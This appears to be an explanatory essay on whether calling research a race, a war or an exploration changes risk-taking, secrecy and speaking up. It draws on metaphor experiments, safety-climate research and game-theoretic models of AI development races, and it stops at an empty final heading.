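# Whether calling research a race, a war or an exploration changes how safely people work

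## The question and the terms it needs

Leaders of research organisations often use metaphors to describe a project to their staff, such as a race against another laboratory, a war on a disease or an expedition into unknown territory. They do so to motivate people and explain why the work matters. The description may also affect how safely people work, by changing how much risk they accept, how much they keep secret and whether they raise concerns. Psychologists and management scholars have studied parts of this question for decades, mostly in factories and hospitals. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took it up in the late 2010s, because politicians and company heads so often describe AI development as a race.

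Suppose a laboratory is developing an implantable heart pump while a rival company works on a similar one. The laboratory's director might tell her engineers that they are in a race, that they are four months ahead, and that the first pump on sale will take most of the market. She might instead say that they are at war with heart failure, which kills people every day the pump is late, or that they are explorers, since nobody has built such a pump before or knows what the tests will show. Three days later, an engineer notices that a seal leaked in one of forty test runs. Finding out why would take three weeks.

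After the race speech, the engineer might write the leak off as a quirk of the test bench, because spending the three weeks would reduce a lead that everyone in the building is tracking. The war speech could push the engineer either way. Soldiers accept losses and do not argue with orders, but a pump that leaks inside a patient helps the enemy. An explorer would find the leak interesting and tell colleagues about it, though explorers are also known for treating danger as part of the trip. These are guesses, and a sensible person could make the opposite guess each time. The leak, the rival and the three weeks are the same in all three versions. Evidence is needed on whether Monday's speech affects what the engineer does on Thursday, and if so how much.

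### Frames, metaphors and missions

A frame is a way of describing a situation that makes some features and responses stand out over others. This definition follows the communication scholar Robert Entman. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, he described framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do. In the race speech to the pump team, the problem is a shrinking lead, the cause is the rival's pace, any slow colleague is to blame for letting the others down, and the remedy is fewer delays. All of this could be true, but the speech leaves out the seal.

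In *Framing for Learning*, the management scholar Amy Edmondson (2003) treats a frame as a set of assumptions and beliefs about a situation, usually ones that people don't notice they hold and mistake for fact. An engineer's beliefs can therefore differ from the director's words. For example, an engineer who has sat through five speeches calling the research a race may pay no attention to the sixth. Entman's sense of a frame, the description itself, is easier to use in experiments because an experimenter can change a description directly, but not a belief.

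A project metaphor describes a project as something it is not literally. "War on heart failure" is plainly one. "Race" is harder to classify, because two companies after the same market are close to racing in fact. How close depends on whether their situation has the features of a race, such as a finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line comparable to the Moon in the space race, and that the front-runner's advances tend to help the others advance too. The head of a project can therefore have a real rival and still misjudge the value of coming first.

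Mission framing means telling staff what the work is ultimately for, with or without a metaphor. For example, "People with this pump will be able to climb stairs again" states the purpose literally. The purpose can also be competitive. Edmondson observed surgical teams adopting the same new equipment, and one team understood the purpose as helping patients while another understood it as keeping up with other hospitals.

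The target of a metaphor is what the war or race is against, either a hazard such as a disease or an accident, or a rival such as a company or a country. A war on heart failure and a war on a rival pump maker share a vocabulary, but a leaking seal is a defeat in the first and a three-week delay is a defeat in the second. Speakers also mix war and race freely. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the accompanying letter set out a plan to win the race with China, so the metaphor changed while the target stayed the same. A study of "war language" that doesn't record the target risks averaging together language about hazards and language about rivals.

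### Risk tolerance, secrecy and voice

Risk tolerance is how much chance of harm people accept in exchange for speed or results. Experimenters usually measure it through choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recorded whether participants chose a Safe or an Unsafe move in repeated rounds of a simplified AI race. In workplaces, researchers use evidence such as skipped tests, staff accounts of their own behaviour, or safety inspectors' checklist scores. The two kinds of measure differ considerably because a player in a game can lose points or money, while the pump engineer is weighing a stranger's life against her standing with the director.

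Secrecy is how much information people keep from others who could use it, inside or outside the organisation. Researchers can measure it by counting publications and confidentiality agreements, or by asking staff what they know about neighbouring teams. The survey used in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) includes the statement that the team "is kept in the dark about current developments and future plans". Edmondson included it to measure how well a company supports its teams, but it would also measure internal secrecy.

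Another problem with secrecy is that some writers treat it as a sign that a race is under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect racing to promote secrecy. They also doubt that the United States and China are already racing, partly because they do not see secrecy on the scale of the nuclear arms race. Both views may be right, but a researcher who identifies races by their secrecy cannot then use the same secrecy to show what races do.

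Voice is raising a concern, question or objection with someone who could act on it, and its opposite is silence. Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014) defines upward voice as voluntarily passing suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation, and silence as withholding them. Her later review, according to the summary in The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence*, excludes talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. The broader sense is more useful for questions of safety, because a regulator or the colleague who runs the test bench can also act on a leaking seal.

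Silence is hard to measure because there is no event to observe. A month without fault reports may mean that there were no faults or that nobody cared to mention them. Researchers therefore often resort to asking people whether they would speak up, which is different from observing whether they do.

### What staff believe about speaking up and about priorities

Whether the engineer mentions the leak depends partly on what she expects to happen to her if she does. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or mockery. Edmondson measures it by asking team members to rate seven statements on a seven-point scale from very inaccurate to very accurate. The statements include that the team often holds mistakes against people, that members can bring up problems and tough issues, and that it is difficult to ask colleagues for help. Edmondson distinguishes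 this belief from group cohesion, because members of close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. The distinction matters for war and race talk because much of it aims at cohesion. A director's speech could unite the team and also make it harder for anyone to mention the leak.

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how high safety ranks when it conflicts with speed or cost. It can be poor even where psychological safety is good. The engineer may feel free to report the leak but know that the answer will be to carry on. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, explain that staff form this view by looking for a pattern in the cases where safety conflicts with output. They need a pattern because they meet many rules and practices, some of them contradictory, and cannot tell from any single one what comes first. If managers repeatedly ignore safety problems,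 or attend to them only when the schedule allows, staff conclude that the organisation rewards speed.

Zohar and Luria distinguish the climate of the company from the climate of the team. Top managers write the policies, but supervisors decide what to do when a policy is inconvenient. A supervisor who tells workers to disregard certain procedures whenever production falls behind creates a local climate without changing the written rules. Zohar and Luria expect supervisors to influence daily behaviour more than top managers do, because workers get a supervisor's praise or annoyance immediately but wait months for a pay review. A chief executive's metaphor therefore has to pass through supervisors before it reaches workers.

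Stated priorities are what leaders say comes first, and enacted priorities are what their decisions show comes first. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, observe that most if not all companies formally rank employee safety above profit. If nearly every company says this, staff can learn little from it. Daily practice may also drift from formal policy, which organisational researchers call decoupling. This is a reason to expect little from metaphors, since the race speech is only a statement and the engineer will remember whether she got her three weeks.

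Zohar and Polachek also supply the argument for the other side. Supervisors convey their priorities largely by talking, and what they ask about every morning is itself a kind of conduct. A metaphor the director uses once at a staff meeting may be just a slogan, but if supervisors repeat it each time they turn down a request for more testing, it has become part of how the workplace runs.

A near miss is an event that would have been a failure but for luck. Suppose a seal gives way during a trial and a technician who happens to be standing there clamps the line in time. The team can take this as proof that its safeguards work or as a warning that they nearly failed. A frame might affect safety by changing how people interpret such events, even if no one decides to take a bigger risk.

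### Wording and competitive structure

Competitive structure means the real rewards for finishing first and the real losses from finishing second, whatever words people use to describe the situation. Theorists represent these as payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use payoffs to set out a position they reject. Two actors each choose whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Given the racers' ranking of the outcomes, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on how the actors rank the outcomes, and the model does not include anything they say.

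The main difficulty is separating the effect of race talk from the effect of competition, because leaders who talk of a race usually have a rival. Suppose a researcher surveys a hundred laboratories and finds more skipped tests where the director talks of racing. Either the talk or the rival may be responsible. The effect of wording is the difference in skipped tests between race talk and exploration talk when the competition is the same, and the effect of competitive structure is the difference between having a close rival and having none when the talk is the same. Estimating either effect requires laboratories where the talk doesn't match the competition, such as one with a close rival whose director talks of exploration, or one with no rival whose director talks of a race. Such laboratories are probably uncommon, and their directors may well be unusual in other ways.

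The rival named in speeches may also differ from the one creating the pressure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the actual race to AGI as mainly between companies based in the United States, while the public story names China. An employee at one of these companies could hear about China at a staff meeting when the pressure they feel comes from another American company.

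Three causal paths could explain why race talk and risk taking occur together. The first is that words may change behaviour. An engineer hears a speech that calls the research a race, thinks about who is in the lead, and ignores a leak that she would not have ignored after a different speech in the same market.

Pressure may also cause both the words and the behaviour. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk, but they note that the rhetoric also reflects real shifts in strategy, with research groups competing for a small pool of talent and countries announcing ambitions to lead. If pressure fully explained both, a director who banned the word "race" would change how people talk but not how safely they work. Similarly, a director may already want to skip the tests and find a reason afterwards.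 Arbel and Tokson allow for this when they suggest that an AI race may give laboratories that neglect safety a "convenient alibi".

Finally, the words may change the pressure people work under. Rendall and colleagues think that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Arbel and Tokson describe a loop in which each country's faster investment looks aggressive to the other, the other responds, and the response then seems to confirm that the race was real all along. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), officials and companies also use arms-race talk to hold off rules at home and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. Where no rule makes everybody test, a laboratory that stops to test falls behind those that don't. These arguments concern governments, but the same loop could occur between two pump makers.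 If the rival hears about the director's speech and shortens its own testing, the engineers will be in the race she described.

All of this can happen at once, but each possibility has a different remedy. If words change behaviour, the director can make the laboratory safer by talking differently. If pressure drives everything, she has to change deadlines, bonuses or the terms on which the company competes. If words change the pressure, what she says in public matters at least as much as what she says to her staff.

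### What each kind of evidence can show

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, includes a quantity called enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how bad a firm thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A leader's language might plausibly raise or lower that number, but the model cannot show whether it does, because theory shows only what follows from assumed incentives.

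Experiments on wording come closest to isolating the effect of words on behaviour. The experimenter randomly assigns people different descriptions of the same problem, so incentives cannot explain a difference between the groups. But participants encounter the wording only briefly, among strangers, and with little at stake. These limits are a bigger problem for studying voice than for studying risk tolerance because, as Edmondson argues, beliefs about how colleagues will react build up over time and cannot form meaningfully in a laboratory. Experiments on leaders' messages add a speaker with some authority, though seldom one who controls the participants' careers.

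Trials in real workplaces involve people who have careers and a history there. Zohar and Polachek, for instance, randomly chose which supervisors would receive feedback on how their workers had understood their daily messages about safety and production. But a supervisor who starts to talk differently may also start to decide differently, and the trial then measures the combined effect. Field comparisons without random assignment, such as Edmondson's of hospitals, are weaker evidence of cause, because leaders who choose different descriptions also differ in temperament, skill and much else.

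Studies of real competition measure how much pressure alone changes behaviour. This puts a rough upper limit on how much words could explain, but the studies rarely record what managers said. None of these designs runs long enough, or looks far enough outside the organisation, to show words changing the pressure. Case histories can, because memos, minutes and testimony record the order of speeches, deadlines and decisions. But each case has only one combination of words and pressure, and the best-documented projects tend to be those that ended in major success or disaster, described by witnesses who already knew the outcome.

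## How wording could change safety choices

A director's speech could affect what the pump engineer does about the leaking seal. It could change what she thinks the project demands, how hard she looks for mistakes, whether objecting feels disloyal, or what she expects the rival laboratory to do. Psychologists and game theorists have studied these possibilities, usually for other purposes, and their theories often give conflicting predictions about the effects of calling research a race, a war or an exploration.

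### What people infer from a metaphor

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people use metaphors to think and act as well as to talk. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) describes a metaphor as applying part of the structure of one activity to another. In their analysis, war involves adversaries who aim for victory, and its parts include attack, defence, retreat and truce. Someone who thinks of an argument as a war therefore sees the other speaker as an adversary and tries to win. In *Metaphors We Live By*, they imagine a culture that thinks of argument as a dance, in which the participants are performers who aim for balance. People there would behave so differently that outsiders might not recognise it as arguing.

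The same method leads to the earlier guesses about how the engineer would treat the leak after each speech. It also predicts that staff will guard information when their research is called a war, because wars involve secrets worth keeping, and share it when the research is called an exploration, because much of what an expedition brings home is information.

Real wars and expeditions are less tidy than that. Roald Amundsen hid his plan to head for the South Pole from his rival Robert Falcon Scott, and from most of his own crew, until the voyage was under way. Wars include retreats, so a director could present a three-week pause as regrouping. Lakoff and Johnson hold that only some of the structure carries over, which leaves open what a given listener will pick up, so a determined theorist could explain almost any result afterwards. Their evidence also comes mainly from language, such as English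 phrases about attacking positions and shooting down claims, and only experiments can show whether a different word leads to different conduct.

### Eagerness and vigilance

The psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguishes two ways of pursuing the same goal. People in a promotion focus think about accomplishments and aspirations. They notice gains and missed gains, and worry about errors of omission, such as holding back a pump that would have worked. People in a prevention focus think about safety and responsibilities. They notice losses and avoided losses, and worry about errors of commission, such as selling a pump that leaks. Upbringing can give people a lasting tendency toward either focus, but Higgins argues in *Beyond Pleasure and Pain* that a passing situation can also induce one. One of his examples is a boss's feedback to an employee, and a director's speech might work similarly.

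On this theory, exploration talk should produce a promotion focus, because explorers seek something new. War talk should produce a prevention focus, because it is about threats and duties, so an engineer who hears it should check the seal more carefully. Race talk could produce either, because a director can promise a gain ("we can be first") or warn of a loss ("we must not lose our lead"), and may well do both in one speech.

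A prevention focus doesn't always make people cautious. In the experiments in *When risk-seeking becomes a tactical necessity* (Scholer, Zou and colleagues, 2010), participants invested money, learned that they had lost it, and then chose between a safer and a riskier stock. Those with a stronger prevention focus were more likely to choose the riskier stock when only that stock could win back the loss. They were less likely to choose it when the safer stock could also win back the loss. War talk could therefore encourage staff at a laboratory that has fallen behind to skip tests, if they think of second place as a loss and see no slower way to recover it. Falling behind also led to unsafe moves in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment.

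Zou and Scholer (2016), in *Motivational Affordance and Risk-Taking Across Decision Domains*, found that people with stronger prevention motivation took less risk in all six areas studied, including health and safety, ethics and gambling. Stronger promotion motivation went with more risk only in social and investment decisions. If this carries over to laboratories, the eagerness engineers feel when research is called an exploration may do little harm. The greater danger would be that exploration talk replaces the talk of duty that keeps them careful.

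### Threat, loyalty and dissent

Higgins's theory is about individuals, and a group of watchful people can still be bad at hearing bad news. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that a threat to a group's vital interests narrows its attention, moves control up the hierarchy and makes members fall back on what they have practised most. When members blame an outside source and think they can win, Staw and colleagues expect them to unite, back their leader and play down dissenting views. When members blame their own organisation or expect to lose, Staw and colleagues predict that cohesion will fall and dissent will appear.

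The effect of a speech about a war on a rival should then depend on who is ahead. At a laboratory with a four-month lead, the speech should discourage the engineer from mentioning the leak. At a laboratory that is far behind and losing hope, it should discourage her less, though the results of Scholer and colleagues suggest that her coworkers will be more willing to take risks.

Describing research as a war could also make people both more vigilant and less willing to voice dissent. The engineer would then find more leaks but report fewer of them, so the laboratory's fault log would look better than before.

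Rigidity can sometimes help. Staff who have run the full set of tests for ten years may keep running them under pressure because that is what they know, and Staw and colleagues accept that old routines can be right when conditions change gradually. It is also unclear whether a war on heart failure involves a threat in their sense, since the disease threatens patients and not the laboratory. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research that followed the 1981 paper, lists which kinds of threat produce rigidity as a question researchers still need to clarify.

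Staw and colleagues built their case from other people's research. Experimenters have tested a related idea, groupthink, in which a group agrees too early and stops weighing alternatives. Choi and Kim (1999) write in their summary of the laboratory work that external threat, and time pressure in particular, appears to promote symptoms of groupthink. Time pressure is more typical of races than of wars, so calling research a race may discourage dissent more than calling it a war. But the evidence is thin. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues describe the experimental support for groupthink as weak in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, though they did produce poor decisions by combining labels that built group cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem.

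Speaking up can also mean choosing between loyalty to colleagues and fairness to the people who would be harmed. If a friend of the engineer designed the seal, reporting the leak may feel like a betrayal, but keeping quiet is unfair to patients. A leader who talks of comrades and enemies makes loyalty matter more, and makes an engineer who calls the regulator look like a deserter. Exploration talk also stresses dependence on companions, but it involves no enemy who could benefit from a complaint. Loyalty can also be a reason to speak up, since an engineer who thinks the leak will ruin the company protects her colleagues by telling the director. War talk should therefore reduce reports to outsiders more than reports to the boss.

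### Moral credit

Moral licensing means feeling entitled to behave worse in one respect because one has done good in another. An engineer who gave up a better-paid job to fight heart failure may feel entitled to be less strict about the test schedule. Describing work as a war on a hazard encourages this, and so does plain mission framing, because both remind staff how much good they are doing. The same reminder could equally make staff more careful, because someone who sees herself as protecting patients will not want to ship a leaking pump. Perhaps praise for what staff have already done encourages moral licensing, while talk of what they still owe patients discourages it. Experimenters could test this with speeches that differ only in which of the two they include.

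Talk of a noble purpose can also change how staff see their rivals. People who believe their own laboratory is the responsible one have reason to think everyone would suffer if another laboratory won. In models of races, that belief can be very damaging.

### Enmity in a two-team race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first AI, though the model is also meant for other technology races. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

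Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level s. If the follower stays out, the leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so staying out is worth s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting precautions to just below s − Δ. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. The follower therefore stays out as long as

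s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. The technology and the lead are the same in both cases, and only how much the teams mind losing to each other has changed.

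War language plausibly raises enmity (e). A director who calls the other pump maker an enemy is telling her staff that it would be very bad if that company won. Race language probably has a weaker effect, since most runners can accept losing to another runner. Calling heart failure the enemy might lower enmity, because a rival's working pump would also save patients. Rendall and colleagues describe what high enmity could look like in AI, where officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the technology if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

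The formula also implies that hostile wording doesn't always reduce safety. The leader is fully safe as long as e is no greater than Δ, so with a lead of 0.2, a speech that raises enmity from 0.05 to 0.15 has no effect. The e in this condition is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues don't need to specify whose enmity it is, because they give all teams the same e, but the distinction matters for speeches inside one organisation. War talk at the trailing laboratory would make the leading laboratory less safe, while war talk at the leading laboratory would do so only if it made the follower more hostile or made the leader's staff believe that the follower was more hostile.

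In this model a close race is the most dangerous kind, because the leader's safety level approaches zero as its lead shrinks to zero. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, get a different result from a model in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. If the competitors are highly adversarial, a capable laggard cuts corners for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are moderately adversarial, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it has caught up. So when a speaker calls two teams neck and neck, their situation could be dangerous or relatively safe.

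The models do not give a clear answer on secrecy either. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk is lowest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 37.5% chance of disaster in that case, about 59% when all capabilities are public, and about 63% under ordinary secrecy, when each team knows only its own. If capabilities can range up to 2, so that skill counts for more than risk taking, ordinary secrecy becomes safer than openness. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for openness by showing, in a model, that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

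### When a label changes expectations

Words can matter even when they leave everyone's goals alone. Suppose two laboratories each choose between running all their tests, which is safe, and cutting some, which is unsafe. Each laboratory's payoff depends on what the other does:

| Own choice | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both are safe, but one that runs its tests while the other cuts them gets nothing. If p is the director's estimate of the probability that the other laboratory is safe, choosing safe is worth 4p to her and choosing unsafe is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Safe is her best choice only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3.

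A director who puts p at 0.75 expects 3 from running the tests and 2.75 from cutting them, so she runs them. Suppose the trade press then starts calling the market a race, and her estimate drops to 0.6. She now expects 2.4 from running the tests and 2.6 from cutting them, so she cuts them. The payoffs are the same, and she is no more hostile or reckless than before. If her rival reads the same articles and reasons the same way, both will cut their tests, and each will have been right to trust the other less, much as in the loop between countries that Arbel and Tokson describe.

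This is a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what the other player is likely to do. A label that moves p from 0.95 to 0.7 doesn't change the choice, because both figures are above the threshold. The label's effect also depends on who hears it. An article that both directors read can change what each expects of the other, while a private speech at one laboratory directly affects only that laboratory's expectations.

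If the payoff for being unsafe against a safe rival is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, like the race to AGI described earlier. Cutting tests now gives a higher payoff whether the rival is safe (5 rather than 4) or unsafe (2 rather than 0), so p no longer matters. A label should not change the choices of players who care only about their own payoffs. If it does change choices in a prisoner's dilemma experiment, the players must care about something else, such as fairness or how they look to others, or have misunderstood the game.

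### Predictions for each frame

*War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018) reviewed the research and concluded that the effects of war metaphors depend on context and that blanket verdicts are misguided. The table below therefore separates war metaphors by what the war is against. Each prediction compares the frame with a neutral description of the same work under the same competition. Where the theories conflict, the table gives both predictions.

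| Frame | Risk tolerance | Secrecy | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race against a rival | Higher, especially when behind; lower if the speech stresses protecting a lead | Higher towards the rival, with little change among colleagues | Lower, because of time pressure |
| War on a rival | Higher through enmity; lower through vigilance, unless the laboratory is behind | Higher outside, and inside too as control moves up the hierarchy | Lower while staff expect to win, especially to outsiders; higher once they expect to lose |
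| War on a hazard | Lower through vigilance and reduced enmity; higher if staff feel they have earned some slack | Lower towards others who fight the same hazard | Higher, because a hidden fault helps the enemy; lower if leaders expect obedience |
| Exploration | Higher through eagerness, though perhaps not in decisions about safety | Lower, unless being first matters | Higher, because a surprise counts as a finding |
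| Mission framing without a metaphor | Lower if it stresses what staff owe others; higher if it praises what they have done | Lower if a rival's success would also serve the mission; higher if staff trust only their own laboratory | Higher if duty to the people at risk outweighs loyalty to colleagues |

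## Experiments that change only a metaphor or a label

An experiment about climate change comes closest to comparing the director's war speech with her race speech. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, asked people to read a short article about American efforts to reduce carbon emissions. One version called these efforts a war against climate change, another called them a race against it, and a third used no metaphor and referred to the issue of climate change. According to The Conversation, 3,000 Americans took part online, and the metaphors continued through the text. For example, the country would "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version.

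People who read the war version of the article thought the problem more urgent and more risky than people who read the race version, and said they were more willing to change their behaviour. Readers of the neutral version tended to fall in between, so war wording may have raised concern, race wording may have lowered it, or both. The result was the same whether the article set a near or a distant deadline. The researchers suggest that war makes people think of death, destruction and the consequences of defeat, which makes them keen to avoid losing, a motivation similar to Higgins's prevention focus.

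However, the versions differed in more than their metaphors. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) reprint the war and neutral texts in *The climate battle in America*. The neutral text refers to the "use of natural resources", while the war text refers to their "destruction". That is a more serious accusation, not a metaphor, and it might worry readers even in an article that never mentioned war. The experiment therefore can't show that the metaphor is responsible for the effect. It may still be a fair guide to the effect of war speeches, because a director who switches from neutral talk to war talk will probably make similar changes.

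Races also involve speed, and the same team tested wording about speed separately. In *Thinking about the future* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017), 2,362 people read a similar article in fast or slow language, with the country "racing" or "inching" towards a solution in some versions. The speed made no difference to how serious they thought climate change was. They thought it slightly more serious, by about 0.07 standard deviations, when the article described climate change as approaching them than when it described them as approaching climate change. Their existing beliefs about global warming mattered far more than any of the wording.

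Later tests of war wording have had mixed results. *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena* (Hinić, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, adapted the article for Croatia and compared a war version with one that called climate change a problem. It did not test a race version. On a five-point scale, the 310 participants rated urgency at an average of 4.24 after the war text and 4.21 after the neutral one. Willingness to change behaviour averaged 3.49 after the war text and 3.53 after the neutral one. None of the differences was statistically significant.

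This is weaker evidence against a war effect than it looks. Hinić found her participants through Facebook groups and acquaintances, and their average belief that climate change is happening was 4.78 out of 5, which left little room for wording to persuade anyone. With 179 people in the war groups and 131 in the others, the study also had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Hinić describes the effect in the original American experiment as small, so her study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

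Gaele and colleagues tested a more dramatic war text, which included an enemy to keep away, on 126 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Average support for climate action rose from 28.86 to 29.64 out of 42 in the war group and did not change significantly in the neutral group. The increase came mainly from Democrats. Republicans who read the war text became more afraid but not significantly more supportive. A frightening speech might similarly alarm engineers without changing what they do.

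Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic also found that changing the metaphor had little effect. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* found that war wording did not make participants as a whole more likely to choose warlike responses to the pandemic, although it did have this effect on right-wing participants. Hinić cites another experiment in which people proposed similar measures whether they had read about the pandemic described as a war, a football match or a dance.

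### Enemies and self-restraint

War wording may affect different kinds of caution differently. In *The war on prevention* (2015), the psychologists Hauser and Schwarz made small changes to health information so that some participants read about cancer as an enemy. Hauser told Cancer Today that five key words in a paragraph, including "hostile", were enough to change people's intentions. Participants who read them were less willing to limit themselves by avoiding red meat, alcohol or high-calorie food.

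They did not make up for this by becoming more watchful. Schwarz told USC Today that battle metaphors didn't make healthy people more inclined to get screened or make possible warning signs seem more urgent to them. His explanation is that people associate war with big weapons, so modest changes in how they live don't feel like a way to fight one.

In other experiments, hostile metaphors made people more willing to take precautions. Hauser and Schwarz (2020), in *The War on Prevention II*, mention research in which describing the sun as hostile made people more willing to wear sunscreen, particularly if they feared hostility. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* cites an experiment in which people were more inclined to get a flu shot after reading a comparison of the flu to an invading army or a wild animal.

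War metaphors may encourage precautions that feel like fighting a threat, such as putting on sunscreen or getting vaccinated, and discourage those that feel like restraint, such as eating less meat. This explanation fits the results but was formed after they were known, and Hauser and Fleming caution that a metaphor's effect in a new area is hard to predict without testing it there. The cancer experiments also measured intentions, not what people later ate or drank.

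If the pattern holds in laboratories, the effect of a war metaphor on safety depends on which precaution a project needs. An engineer at war with heart failure might gladly run extra tests at night or design a second seal, but resist the three-week pause that the leak calls for, because pausing is a form of restraint. In theory, war on a hazard looked like one of the safer frames, because a hidden fault helps the enemy. The cancer results suggest that it could still make people reluctant to stop, even when stopping is the best way to protect patients.

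### Crime as a beast or a virus

The longest dispute over metaphor experiments concerns crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people what to do about a real virus or wild beast in a city. People wanted to find the source of the virus and bring in prevention and social reforms, but to catch the beast and then cage or kill it. Other participants then read about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Those who read that crime was a beast proposed more enforcement, such as more police patrols, than those who read that it was a virus. Changing a single word was enough to produce this difference, and few participants could remember the word afterwards. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the text, which suggests that the metaphor works by shaping how people understand what follows.

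Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four further experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version that called crime a problem, and tested the texts with and without other words that might support either metaphor, such as "ravaging" and "succumbed". The table shows participants' average preference for enforcement after reading. A score of 0 means that a participant's top two choices were both social reforms, and 2 means that both were enforcement.

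| Experiment | Participants | Beast | Virus | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Netherlands) | 253 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 2 (United States) | 259 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 3 (United States) | 252 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| 4 (United States) | 1,026 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

The beast text produced the lowest scores in all three American experiments, although it should have produced the highest. None of the differences was significant. The first three experiments each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so Steen and colleagues ran a fourth that was large enough to have at least an 80% chance. In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading that crime was rising moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read, and the choice of metaphor made no measurable difference. In the second, for example, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

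In reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had changed how they understood one of the answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, since the first experiments in 2011. They ran new experiments and a new survey of what the answers meant to people, and reanalysed another laboratory's data. They found an effect of the metaphor once they took current attitudes to crime into account.

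The reply has some merit, because Steen and colleagues followed the original scoring, which counted neighbourhood watches as enforcement. If people no longer see them that way, the scores are partly noise. But rescoring old data also gives researchers more chances to find the effect they expect. A single word probably can sometimes influence a choice between policies, but too weakly for the effect to survive modest changes in measurement. Such an effect would be hard to notice in a laboratory where deadlines and bonuses also influence behaviour.

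*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a broader review, also reports that the average effects of framing tend to be small, partly because they differ so much between audiences and situations. It cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) which found that health messages told as stories were more persuasive than other health messages, with a correlation of 0.06. That accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. The effect of metaphors may be larger or smaller than that of stories.

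The review also finds that framing effects can weaken or disappear when people already hold strong views. Only Democrats and Independents responded to the crime metaphors, perhaps because Republicans favoured enforcement whatever they read. In the pandemic experiment, right-wing participants were the ones who responded. Because the effects appear in different subgroups in different experiments, some may be due to chance. Flusberg and Thibodeau (2023) say in *Why is Mother Earth on Life Support?* that there are few large, systematic and replicable experiments on environmental metaphors.

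### Names for games

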